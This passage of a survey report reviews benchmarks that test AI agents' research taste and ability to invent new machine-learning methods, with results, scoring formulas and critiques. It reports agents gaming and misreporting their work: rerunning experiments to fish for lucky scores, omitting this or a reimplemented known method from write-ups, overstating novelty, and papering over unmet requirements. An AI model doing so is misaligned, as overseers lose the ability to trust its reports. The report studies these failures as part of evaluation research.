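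Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, worked on a much larger scale. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers from the same field and period where one had many more citations. They then trained open models to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked that paper with the pair shown in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

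Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 1,000 test pairs from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, and the difference is small enough to be chance. The trained model was also right on 83.1% of pairs from 2025, after the period its training pairs covered, and on 88.5% of pairs ranked by ICLR review scores. It had therefore learned something broader than the citation habits of particular years.

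Models probably did so much better here than on TastyBench partly because the question was easier. Tong and colleagues chose pairs with large differences in citations, and the abstract of a finished paper often states how well the method worked, which a researcher choosing an experiment does not yet know. Citations also depend on fashion and timing, and the data exclude failed ideas that never became papers.

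These weaknesses matter more when the judge is used to train another model. Tong and colleagues rewarded a second model for proposing ideas that their citation judge preferred. After training, its ideas beat those of the untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, but the winners were chosen by three other language models, and nobody carried out any of the ideas, which the execution study shows is necessary.

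### Results of real experiments

An evaluator can also ask an AI which of two ideas worked better, using pairs that researchers have already tested. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) did this with competing methods for the same goal, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. Leading models of the time, including o3, did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models on similar pairs from public leaderboards. But published methods are a biased sample, because most failures remain unpublished.

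TasteVal avoids that bias because its records include the experiments that went badly. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four tasks. They showed a model the task, the earlier experiments in the run with their scores, and a description of the next experiment, and asked it to predict its validation score.

The tasks use different units, so Jaffe and Sherburn divide each prediction's error by the typical change between earlier scores in the same run:

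$$\text{scaled error} = \min\left(2,\ \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{\text{mean change between consecutive earlier scores}}\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted score and $y$ is the real one. Suppose a run's first three scores were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.56. The changes are 0.10 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.07. If the model predicts 0.62 for the next experiment and the result is 0.585, the error is 0.035 and the scaled error is 0.035 / 0.07 = 0.5. The limit of 2 keeps a few very bad predictions from dominating the average.

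Always predicting the run's latest score gives an average error of 0.608, and always predicting its best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated this minimum error at 0.211. They left out the variation in how the Coder implements a description, so the real minimum is probably higher.

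Models have closed about half the gap between the latest-score baseline and the noise floor, which corresponds to an error of roughly 0.41. The error has fallen by about 0.05 per year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This progress is much slower than the recent growth in TasteVal's compute multiplier, so better score forecasting may explain only a small part of that growth. A good Researcher must also recognise which experiments would be informative, and experiments with easily predicted results often aren't informative.

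*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better predictions lead to better research. The agent worked on AIRS-Bench, with the benchmark's usual 24 hours per run. At each step it wrote 15 possible changes to its solution. A language model compared them in a knockout tournament, using the code and the scores of earlier attempts, and the agent ran only the winner.

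| How the agent chose | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model compared the candidates | 0.711 |
| A model compared them after short pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running every candidate and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 |

The last row is an upper bound, because the time spent on rejected candidates did not count against the 24 hours. Judgment alone achieved about 42% of the possible gain, and judgment with pilot experiments achieved about 70%. Both methods matched the random version's final score after about 15 hours. The improvement is only just statistically significant, even though testing each method took 4,800 GPU-hours.

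Foster and colleagues also built a cheaper test from 1,000 pairs of candidates in old runs. The right answer was the candidate that led to the better solution later in the search, so a change could count as good even if it did not help immediately. Three leading models chose correctly 65% to 67% of the time, and combining their reasoning raised this to 69%. Letting GPT-5 run pilot experiments helped much more, raising accuracy to 78.5% with five minutes of experiments but only to 84.0% with four hours. The stored answers are biased toward candidates that scored well early, because the old search spent more time improving them and so gave them more chances to lead to the better solution.

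### Which right answer to use

For a forecaster who wants to know whether AI can save experimental compute, realised outcomes are the best choice of right answer. Of the four kinds, only realised outcomes can show that the experts were wrong. They also need not be expensive, because any benchmark that runs experiments produces them as a by-product. However, they exist mainly for short experiments with a clear score.

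Expert preference is more useful where no such score exists, as in much of AI safety research and in choosing which questions to study. A benchmark that uses it should report how often experts agree with each other, and needs several hundred pairs before small differences between models are meaningful. Reviewers' verdicts are better suited to the narrower purpose of testing whether a model can catch flawed designs before an agent spends money on them. Citations are the weakest of the four as evidence that a model can recognise ideas that work, so they are best kept for training data and for predicting a paper's influence.

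An evaluator can also save money by having experts rate several hundred proposals and agents carry out only a random sample of them, to show how well the ratings predict results. A TasteVal run with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $282. At that rate, trying 43 ideas would cost about $12,000, a tenth of what the execution study paid people. Agents may fail at ideas that a skilled person could make work, so researchers would need to retry some of the failed ideas.

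## Asking agents to discover methods they have not seen

To test whether an agent can produce good ideas and not only judge them, an evaluator can start from a recent paper that introduced a better method. The evaluator removes the new method from the paper's code and keeps the problem, the data, the older methods and the scoring program. The evaluator then has an agent try to beat the older methods, using a model that finished training before the paper appeared, and compares the agent's score with the paper's.

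Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built five tasks this way for *ResearchGym*. They began with 1,387 papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They used GPT-5 to extract facts such as whether the code was public and how much GPU memory the experiments needed, filtered the papers down to 90 based on these facts, and chose five by hand. One of these is about teaching an image classifier new categories without it forgetting the old ones. After deleting each paper's method, they temporarily put it back to confirm that the code still reproduced the published scores.

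The agents worked on a single A100 for 12 hours, and the best run on each task got another 12. They could search the web, but only for pages from before October 2024, and Garikaparthi and colleagues blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers. (*InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 tasks in language-model research, has a different environment that is also called ResearchGym.)

### Measuring the recovered gain

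Suppose the paper's method raised a score from 60 to 70 and the agent reaches 63.5. The agent has recovered 3.5 of the 10 points, or 35% of the gain:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{paper}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

PostTrainBench Lite uses the same formula with a different reference, but it limits scores to between 0 and 1. The scale here has no such limits, so an agent that beats the paper's result scores above 1, and an agent that does worse than the older method scores below 0.

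Garikaparthi and colleagues instead divide the agent's score by the paper's score, which can give a very different impression. The table shows the best of three GPT-5 runs on four of their tasks, using one measure from each. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Task | Older method | Paper's method | Agent | Agent ÷ paper | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new image categories | 86.75 | 88.01 | 80.42 | 0.91 | −5.0 |
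| Finding the caption for an image | 60.65 | 63.35 | 58.95 | 0.93 | −0.6 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 | 1.27 | 9.4 |
| Reusing experience in reinforcement learning | 3,395 | 4,102 | 1,407 | 0.34 | −2.8 |

On image categories, the agent started with code for a method that reaches 86.75% accuracy, and its own method scored 6.3 points lower. The paper's method improved on the starting method by 1.3 points. Because the two methods were so close, the agent reached 91% of the paper's accuracy, which looks like a near success, even though it did worse than the code it was given.

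The share of the gain becomes unreliable when the paper's improvement is small. On the time-series task, the new method added 0.015, while the two published results had standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.007. The agent's improvement of 0.141 is large compared with this noise, but its share of 9.4 comes from dividing by 0.015, which could easily have been half or twice as big. The same run also scored below the older method on the task's second measure, 0.525 against 0.573. Evaluators who use this formula should choose papers with gains many times larger than the noise.

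Garikaparthi and colleagues count the time-series run as the only one of 15 that beat the older methods. Progress typically stopped after about nine hours, and the 12 extra hours did not help. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which ran in their developers' own scaffolds, were similarly unreliable. All three models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how current agents would do.

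### Epoch AI's test with SDPO

InnovationEval, by Owen and Bye, used newer models and far more computing power. Epoch AI published its early results in October 2026. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to develop a new post-training technique that scored better than a strong existing one. This meant finding an idea, implementing it, analysing the results and trying again. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique from January 2026 in which a language model acts as its own teacher and learns from its earlier mistakes.

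GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. However, its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the share fell to 15%. If the existing technique scored 60 and SDPO scored 70, Sol's score would drop from 63.5 to 61.5. Even the remaining improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

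Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, and some scored higher than others through random variation. For example, if a useless method scores 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs, the best of ten runs will score about 63.1. If SDPO scores 70, the agent will appear to have recovered 31% of SDPO's gain.

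The run records show that both models recognised that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved copy of the model during training. In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol did not mention its repeats in its write-up. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. An evaluator can remove most of the inflation by retraining the submitted method several times and averaging the scores, but this takes more GPU time.

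The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described the mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledged existing work, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had built on it. None of this was directly untrue, but a reader would not learn that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. A person therefore had to check every result, which reduces the benefit of automating the research.

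### Ideas and execution

An agent may recover little of the gain because it never had the right idea, or because it had the idea but could not make it work. An evaluator can separate these causes by running the task again and giving the agent the paper. If an agent recovered 15% of the gain without the paper and 60% with it, the missing idea would account for 45 percentage points of the shortfall and poor execution for the other 40.

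Owen and Bye ran a version of this test by accident. Before they finished their write-up, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out. Both models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score.

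Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result, so execution was a serious obstacle even for an agent that knew what to build. Better execution alone might not have been enough for the first two agents, since neither had found an idea comparable to SDPO.

ResearchGym includes a similar test in which GPT-5 received a short description of the withheld idea, without code or settings. The hint helped on a task that involved splitting materials-science text into tokens, raising the normalised score from 0.49 in the best ordinary run to 0.83. On the image-category task, accuracy was slightly lower with the hint than in the best run without it. On the reinforcement-learning task, the agent identified the need for a model to generate extra training experience, but the model it built never generated any. The average return was 71, compared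 with 4,102 in the original paper. No run with a hint beat the older methods, though Garikaparthi and colleagues report only one result per task.

Many of GPT-5's failures came from supervising its jobs poorly. In one run, the agent sent more than 55 messages to check on a training job without noticing that it had stalled. In another, it started three jobs in parallel, took their empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. An experienced engineer would probably have found out why the logs were empty before cancelling the jobs.

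The agents' ideas were also similar. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on image categories, and in every one the agent attached a small trainable component to the network and penalised changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old categories. The agents gave their methods different names, which made the ideas look more varied than they were. The instructions left the approach open and encouraged a literature search, but the agents tended to settle early on one approach, often one suggested by the code they were given.

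### Limiting the ways to improve a score

An agent can raise a score without a new method by tuning the settings, training for longer or building a bigger model. In InnovationEval, people had to separate these gains from those due to a new method afterwards. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2026) rules out many of them in advance. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas, from language models to robotics and weather forecasting, and each task allows changes to only one component of a machine-learning system.

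In a task about optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, the agent can rewrite the optimiser and its learning-rate schedule, but it cannot change how long training lasts or how many examples the model sees at once. Where the agent may redesign the model, a limit on the number of parameters stops it from scoring higher just by making the model larger. These restrictions could also exclude a good idea, so Lyu and colleagues made the editable part just large enough to allow every established strong method for the problem. They accepted a task only if each of those methods, rewritten within the same limits, still reached its published performance.

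They applied a similar check to the size of the experiments. When they reduced the scale to save computing power, the older methods still had to rank in their published order. This partly answers the worry that methods that win at small scale will fail at large scale, though a new method could still behave differently from the older ones as models grow.

In MLS-Bench, the agent receives at least three strong human methods, including the best one that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce, and tries to beat them. The worst of these methods scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. Suppose the worst reaches 70% accuracy, the best reaches 85%, and the maximum is 100%. These three points are evenly spaced, so the scale is linear and an agent that reaches 91% scores 0.7.

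Each task has at least three test settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and Lyu and colleagues combine their scores with a geometric mean. An agent that scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 would have an ordinary average of 0.5, equal to the best human method's score. Its geometric mean is $(0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.1)^{1/3}$, or about 0.37, so success in two settings does not make up for failure in the third.

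The five models that attempted all 140 tasks, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were far from reliably beating the human methods. They were noticeably better at tuning than at finding new methods that held up under these controls, and more attempts, computing power or background material did not close the gap. Human experts who examined the agents' work found that new mechanisms were rare and often weakly justified. Newer models have come out since, and the benchmark is cheap enough to rerun on them. All 140 tasks take 704.7 H100 hours, or about $1,760 at $2.50 an hour, and a 30-task version takes 99.2 hours. One InnovationEval run uses at least four times as much GPU time as the full set.

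### Testing a discovered algorithm on new problems

Even a new method may work only on the data its inventor used to develop it. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, which tests for this by generating tasks with a hidden second stage. In the paper's example, the agent writes two parts of a reinforcement-learning system, the neural network and the loss function that training minimises. It can try its code on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and Freeway, a video game about crossing a road.

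When the agent has finished, the evaluator uses the agent's code to train new systems on two other problems: Pusher, in which a robot arm moves an object, and Craftax, a survival game. DiscoGen creates this part of the task only then, so the agent cannot find it and tailor the code to it. DiscoGen also overwrites any changes the agent made outside the two permitted files. Goldie and colleagues found that algorithms often did worse on the hidden problems than on the visible ones, so a benchmark that scored only the visible problems would overestimate them.

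DiscoGen makes many tasks from few parts by varying which components the agent writes and which datasets it sees. For an area of machine learning with $m$ components, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the code, the number of possible tasks is

$$N = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot b\,(2^m - 1)(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

The 2 is the number of starting points (empty files or working code), and the 3 is the number of goals (performance, speed or low energy use). The first bracket is the number of possible sets of components. The second is the number of ways to divide the datasets into visible, hidden and unused, with at least one visible and one hidden. Six components, ten datasets and two versions of the code give about 43 million tasks.

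Most of those tasks overlap heavily, so they are not 43 million independent tests of research ability. The variety is more useful for training agents than for evaluating them, because an agent cannot memorise the answers to every combination. For evaluation, Goldie and colleagues selected a small fixed set called DiscoBench. An algorithm that performs well on hidden datasets is not necessarily new. An agent that starts with an empty file could write a well-known loss function from memory, and that function would probably transfer well because researchers have tested it widely.

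### Scoring novelty

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, give a solution one score for its improvement and another for its novelty. The improvement $G$ is the difference between the solution's performance and that of the best known solution. The novelty $N$ is the distance to the most similar known solution:

$$N(s) = C(s)\,\min_{h \in S_{\text{known}}} D(s,h)$$

Here $s$ is the agent's solution, and $C(s)$ is 1 if it runs and meets the task's requirements and 0 otherwise. $S_{\text{known}}$ is a collection of human solutions from leaderboards and papers. An AI judge reads summaries of two solutions and estimates the distance $D$ between their methods.

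Suppose the distances from an agent's method to three known solutions are 60, 45 and 10. The novelty score is the smallest distance, 10, because the method closely resembles the third solution. An average would give about 38 and make a near copy look original. Zhang and colleagues then use the two scores together.

| Performance compared with the best known solution | Similar to a known method | Unlike any known method |
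|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | Performance innovation | Breakthrough innovation |
| About equal | Unsuccessful exploration | Conceptual innovation |
| Clearly worse | Unsuccessful exploration | Unsuccessful exploration |

Across 18 tasks from competitions and classic optimisation problems, some agents found unusual methods, but their solutions were too fragile for the novelty to improve performance. Most of these experiments used DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model.

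The novelty score depends on how complete the collection of known solutions is. If the collection leaves out an obscure paper, an agent that copies that paper's method gets a high novelty score. The AI judge can also be wrong about which differences matter. For a forecaster, novelty is therefore more useful as an explanation of a good result than as a score to maximise.

### Limits of using papers as targets

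InnovationEval has so far used only one paper. If an agent's share of the gain varied between papers with a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error would be 0.30 for a result from one paper and 0.095 for an average over ten. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, ten papers would cost $75,000 in GPU time for each model. Agents have done much better on other open problems. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Sol's 15% therefore shows that one capable agent failed on one hard problem, but would be a poor estimate of how often agents can invent methods.

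Published methods are also selected for success. If twenty groups look for a better training technique and one finds it, the paper records the best of twenty attempts. The agents in InnovationEval had to match results selected in this way, which most human researchers might also fail to do with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of the answer. A fair human baseline would give the same problem and budget to several researchers who had not read the paper, but this would be expensive. Without that baseline, the test shows how far an agent is from a successful paper but not how it compares with a typical researcher.

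An agent may also find a good method that has nothing in common with the paper's. The share of the gain gives such a method full credit because it depends only on the score. Checking whether the agent reproduced the paper's idea would penalise originality. But the paper's measures may not capture the advantages of a different method. One that uses half the memory and performs slightly worse would get a low share, although many developers might prefer it. A benchmark can therefore also report training time, as Owen and Bye did, and memory use.

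Finally, each paper works as a target only until new models have trained on it. SDPO was about nine months old when Epoch AI published its results, and two models had already learned about it. ResearchGym's five papers are from 2025, so models released in late 2026 have probably trained on all of them. MLS-Bench is less vulnerable because recalling a method the agent already has cannot raise its score above 0.5, but a model could still beat the listed methods by recalling a newer one. Unpublished work avoids the problem, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes tests in which researchers grade agents' attempts at the questions in their own unpublished papers.

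Replacing the paper every few months keeps the answer secret but makes scores hard to compare, because one paper's gain may be much easier to recover than another's. Running older models on the new paper can help show this difference, since they have not seen it either. If a model that recovered 15% of the gain from one paper recovers 40% from the next, the second paper is probably an easier target. Each run would add about $7,500 to the cost at InnovationEval's budget.

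## Having experts grade open-ended projects

InnovationEval can score a new training technique by how much it improves a model, but many research questions can't be scored this way. For example, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have asked whether one can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control each trait by changing the model's parameters. A good answer might be a working method, or strong evidence that the obvious methods fail. No verifier can tell a strong answer from a weak one, so someone has to read and judge the work. The judge can be a conference reviewer, an AI model or a researcher who has already studied the question.

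### Conference reviewers

Some developers submit their agents' papers to ordinary anonymous peer review. AI Scientist-v2, a system that takes a project from idea to manuscript, produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

Peer review holds agents to the same standard as people, but that standard is unreliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent with each other. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they agree on half of those, each accepts about 12 that the other rejects,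 for roughly 25 disagreements.

Developers can also choose not to report rejected papers. Suppose each of an agent's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance. A developer who submits 20 papers has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and readers who hear only about that success will think the agent is far more reliable than it is. Agents can write papers for about $9 each, so writing 20 would cost only about $180. An acceptance is informative only if the developer also reports how many papers it submitted.

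### AI reviewers

AI models can review far more papers than people can. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26 in which each of 22,977 papers received a review labelled as AI-generated in less than 24 hours. Survey respondents often preferred these reviews to human ones for technical accuracy, but people still made the decisions.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer can make that decision. They used ResearchArena, a simple scaffold in which an agent picks an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. Three agents each wrote 39 papers across 13 areas of computer science. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the manuscript, scored all 117, along with 200 human papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The tool gives no verdict, so Zhang and colleagues read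 each review and labelled it an acceptance or a rejection.

| Papers | Average AI review score (0–10) | Share the AI reviewer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted by ICLR | 5.59 | 76% |
| Human, rejected by ICLR | 5.34 | 52% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 41% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 4.24 | 5% |

On average, Claude Code's papers score as high as a typical human submission. But the AI reviewer barely separates good papers from bad ones. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.52 points for human reviewers. Out of 100 human papers, of which ICLR would accept about 32, the AI reviewer would approve about 60, including only 24 of the accepted ones. Its approval therefore raises the chance that ICLR accepted a paper from 32% to only 41%.

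Reviewers who read only the manuscript also miss problems that are visible in the code. When Zhang and colleagues had three agents review each paper with access to its code and logs, Claude Code's average score fell by 0.85 points and Codex's by 0.42. The researchers then checked the papers by hand and found that the reported results or methods did not match the files in 77% of Kimi Code's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 5% of Codex's. But Codex often ran too few experiments to support a conclusion. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

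These results make it hard to interpret claims that rest on AI reviews alone. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that the Stanford tool and another AI reviewer scored its system's papers higher than the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. This means little if rejected papers score almost as high. Scores also vary by reviewer. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models gave the same five agent-written papers average scores of 5.4 and 4.1. AI reviewers can also miss fabrication. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a test in which ten of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed automated review, and people found fabricated or unsupported claims in the accepted papers.

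### Two shadow evaluations

In August 2026, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tried what they call a shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result as if they were reviewing for a conference. The answer is not yet public, and the graders have spent months on the problem.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, which they call Personas, is the UK AI Security Institute's study of personality traits. The second, by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers.

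Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPU credits, its own computer and full internet access. It could delegate work to other agents and request reviews from several AI tools. The authors wrote the question and helped set the budgets but gave no hints about promising approaches. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times: to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

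| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent diagnosed and fixed repeated crashes on four rented GPU machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures had expected an agent to get stuck on errors. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

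### Where the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs. The first was poor judgment about what makes research convincing. The Personas agent picked five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "formal", and trained models on text typical of each. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list for that trait. This test was partly circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not its personality has changed in any deeper way.

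The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of AI review and revision and got a "Weak Reject" every time. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of running the better experiments they needed. Both agents gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

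In a related failure, neither agent started over. The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could beat simpler ones. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "proof by example", because a few failed attempts cannot show that every attempt would fail. The set-up may have contributed, since the agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had no answer.

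The agents managed their resources badly, which would be an even greater weakness in an agent leading a team. Both spent less than half of their model budget. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions over several days. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had a $60 credit for the strongest AI review tool available to it, but only one agent used the credit.

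To check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a real dataset in which conditions had changed over time or between places, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It had spent most of the money before it began testing its best candidate on a larger scale. The paper again had too few experiments and no new contribution. The original authors' published reviews cover only the Opus 4.8 papers, so this comparison depends on the evaluators' reading of the run.

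### Objections to the method

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, commented informally that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper. An agent could miss that point and still do good research. The graders were also co-authors of the evaluation, and one member of its core team had co-written the original TabPFN paper.

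Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were too poor for bias to have changed the verdict, and they published the reviews so that others could check. The specific criticisms support their reply, since a circular measure is a flaw whatever method the grader prefers. The agents' own AI reviewers found many of the same flaws, but they never accepted a draft and might have rejected good papers too. A better control would be to have other researchers spend six days writing a paper on the same question, then have someone grade it and the agents' work without knowing which was which.

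The sample of only two projects is a more serious limitation. Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave the agents a median 30% chance of writing a paper that the authors would at least weakly accept. If that estimate were right, two projects would both fail 49% of the time. Two failures are statistically compatible with any success rate up to about 78%. Ten failures in ten projects would lower that limit to 26%.

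The short deadline and the scaffold could also have held the agents back. The original authors had months, and the OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the agents left money and time unused, and that the run with more restarts was not clearly worse. Their point about the budget is convincing. Their point about the restarts is weaker, because with only one run per paper, we cannot separate the effect of the restarts from the difficulty of the question.

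In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, core team members Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for their position on self-improving AI. The team thinks such improvement is unlikely to run out of control soon. For future studies, the team wants to include "adversarial collaborators" who expect a different result. It plans a follow-up with more papers, better scaffolds and the models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The team was seeking special access to Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

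Grading more papers will take much more work. The team spent over a hundred hours reading logs, in addition to the days that expert grading takes. At the $119 an hour that TasteVal assumes for experts, the log reading alone would cost about $12,000, twice the model budget for both projects. For that money, an evaluator gets two scores, too few to rank models or fit a trend. But this work revealed that the agents started with good hypotheses and abandoned them after weak tests, which a low score from a verifier would not have shown. A developer can act on that finding, for example by training agents to repeat a promising experiment on better data before they give up.

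### Newer models and criteria written in advance

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, got more scores from each expert by having a model do the grading. Ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and described what a successful follow-up must contain. Lee and colleagues turned these requirements into detailed checklists, which the scientists corrected. Nine agents each attempted every project, and GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 resulting papers. The grading took 63 hours in total, or about 28 minutes per paper.

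The projects are in fields such as quantum computing, chemistry and scientific machine learning, so they only partly overlap with AI research. But the agents include newer models than those in the shadow evaluations. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. GPT-6 Astra came closest, satisfying 84% of the scientists' project-specific items, compared with 80% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 60% for Opus 4.8.

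A score of zero overstates the failure, because one missing file is enough to fail a paper. An agent with an 84% chance of meeting each of 20 independent checklist items would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. In fact, 128 papers lacked adequate files or records, and 83 missed the scientific targets.

The integrity results show more progress. GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while Opus 4.8 did so on none. The checklists are much stricter than the shadow evaluations, where Opus 4.8 did no significant reward hacking. A paper fails for any mismatch between its text and its code, even an accidental one, and all 15 of Opus 4.8's papers had such a mismatch.

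Some of the failures resemble those in the shadow evaluations. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 projects and found that in 34 of them the agent noticed it had not met a requirement and worked around the problem in its write-up when it should have tried again. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. For example, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then used the same schedule to check whether it had finished. The check showed all 41 runs as complete.

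The original scientists also read three anonymous papers for each project. The AI grader agreed with all 41 of their judgments about whether a paper had achieved its goal. This is good evidence that the grader recognises failure, but it may not recognise success, because no paper in the set was fully successful. The checklists covered about three-quarters of the scientists' criticisms of scientific quality and impact, and the grader agreed with only 64% of those.

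One disagreement shows why an expert still has to read some of the papers. The grader gave a materials-science paper full credit for explaining the motivation for its method because the paper compared the method with several earlier ones. The scientist agreed that it made these comparisons but objected that they did not explain why the new method was designed the way it was.

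## Testing research strategy and leadership

In the expert-graded projects, people chose the question and set the budget, and each agent worked on one project at a time. The head of a research programme also has to decide which questions are worth a project, and has to get good work out of other people. Research strategy means deciding what a programme works on and how much it spends on each part, while research leadership covers decisions about the people or agents who do the work.

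Suppose a team of six has four projects and 20,000 GPU-hours for the next six months. Its leader faces decisions like these:

| Ability | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Which problems to pursue | Start a project on training data or one on faster inference |
| Strategy | When to stop | End a project after two months of weak results |
| Strategy | How to divide compute | Give one project 12,000 of the GPU-hours |
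| Strategy | When to scale up | Try a method from a small model in a run 50 times as large |
| Leadership | Assigning work | Give a bug to the person who knows that code |
| Leadership | Checking work | Have someone repeat a surprising result before others build on it |
| Leadership | Resolving disagreement | Settle a dispute about which baseline is fair |
| Leadership | Keeping projects coherent | Have two projects use the same tests so that the team can compare their methods |

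*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that delegating work involves assessing risk as well as splitting up the work, and that this assessment depends partly on how much one trusts the worker.

No public benchmark appears to test whether an agent can divide compute among several AI research projects, or lead a team of researchers working on them. The closest tests cover one of these decisions at a time, or similar decisions outside AI research.

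### Choosing the question

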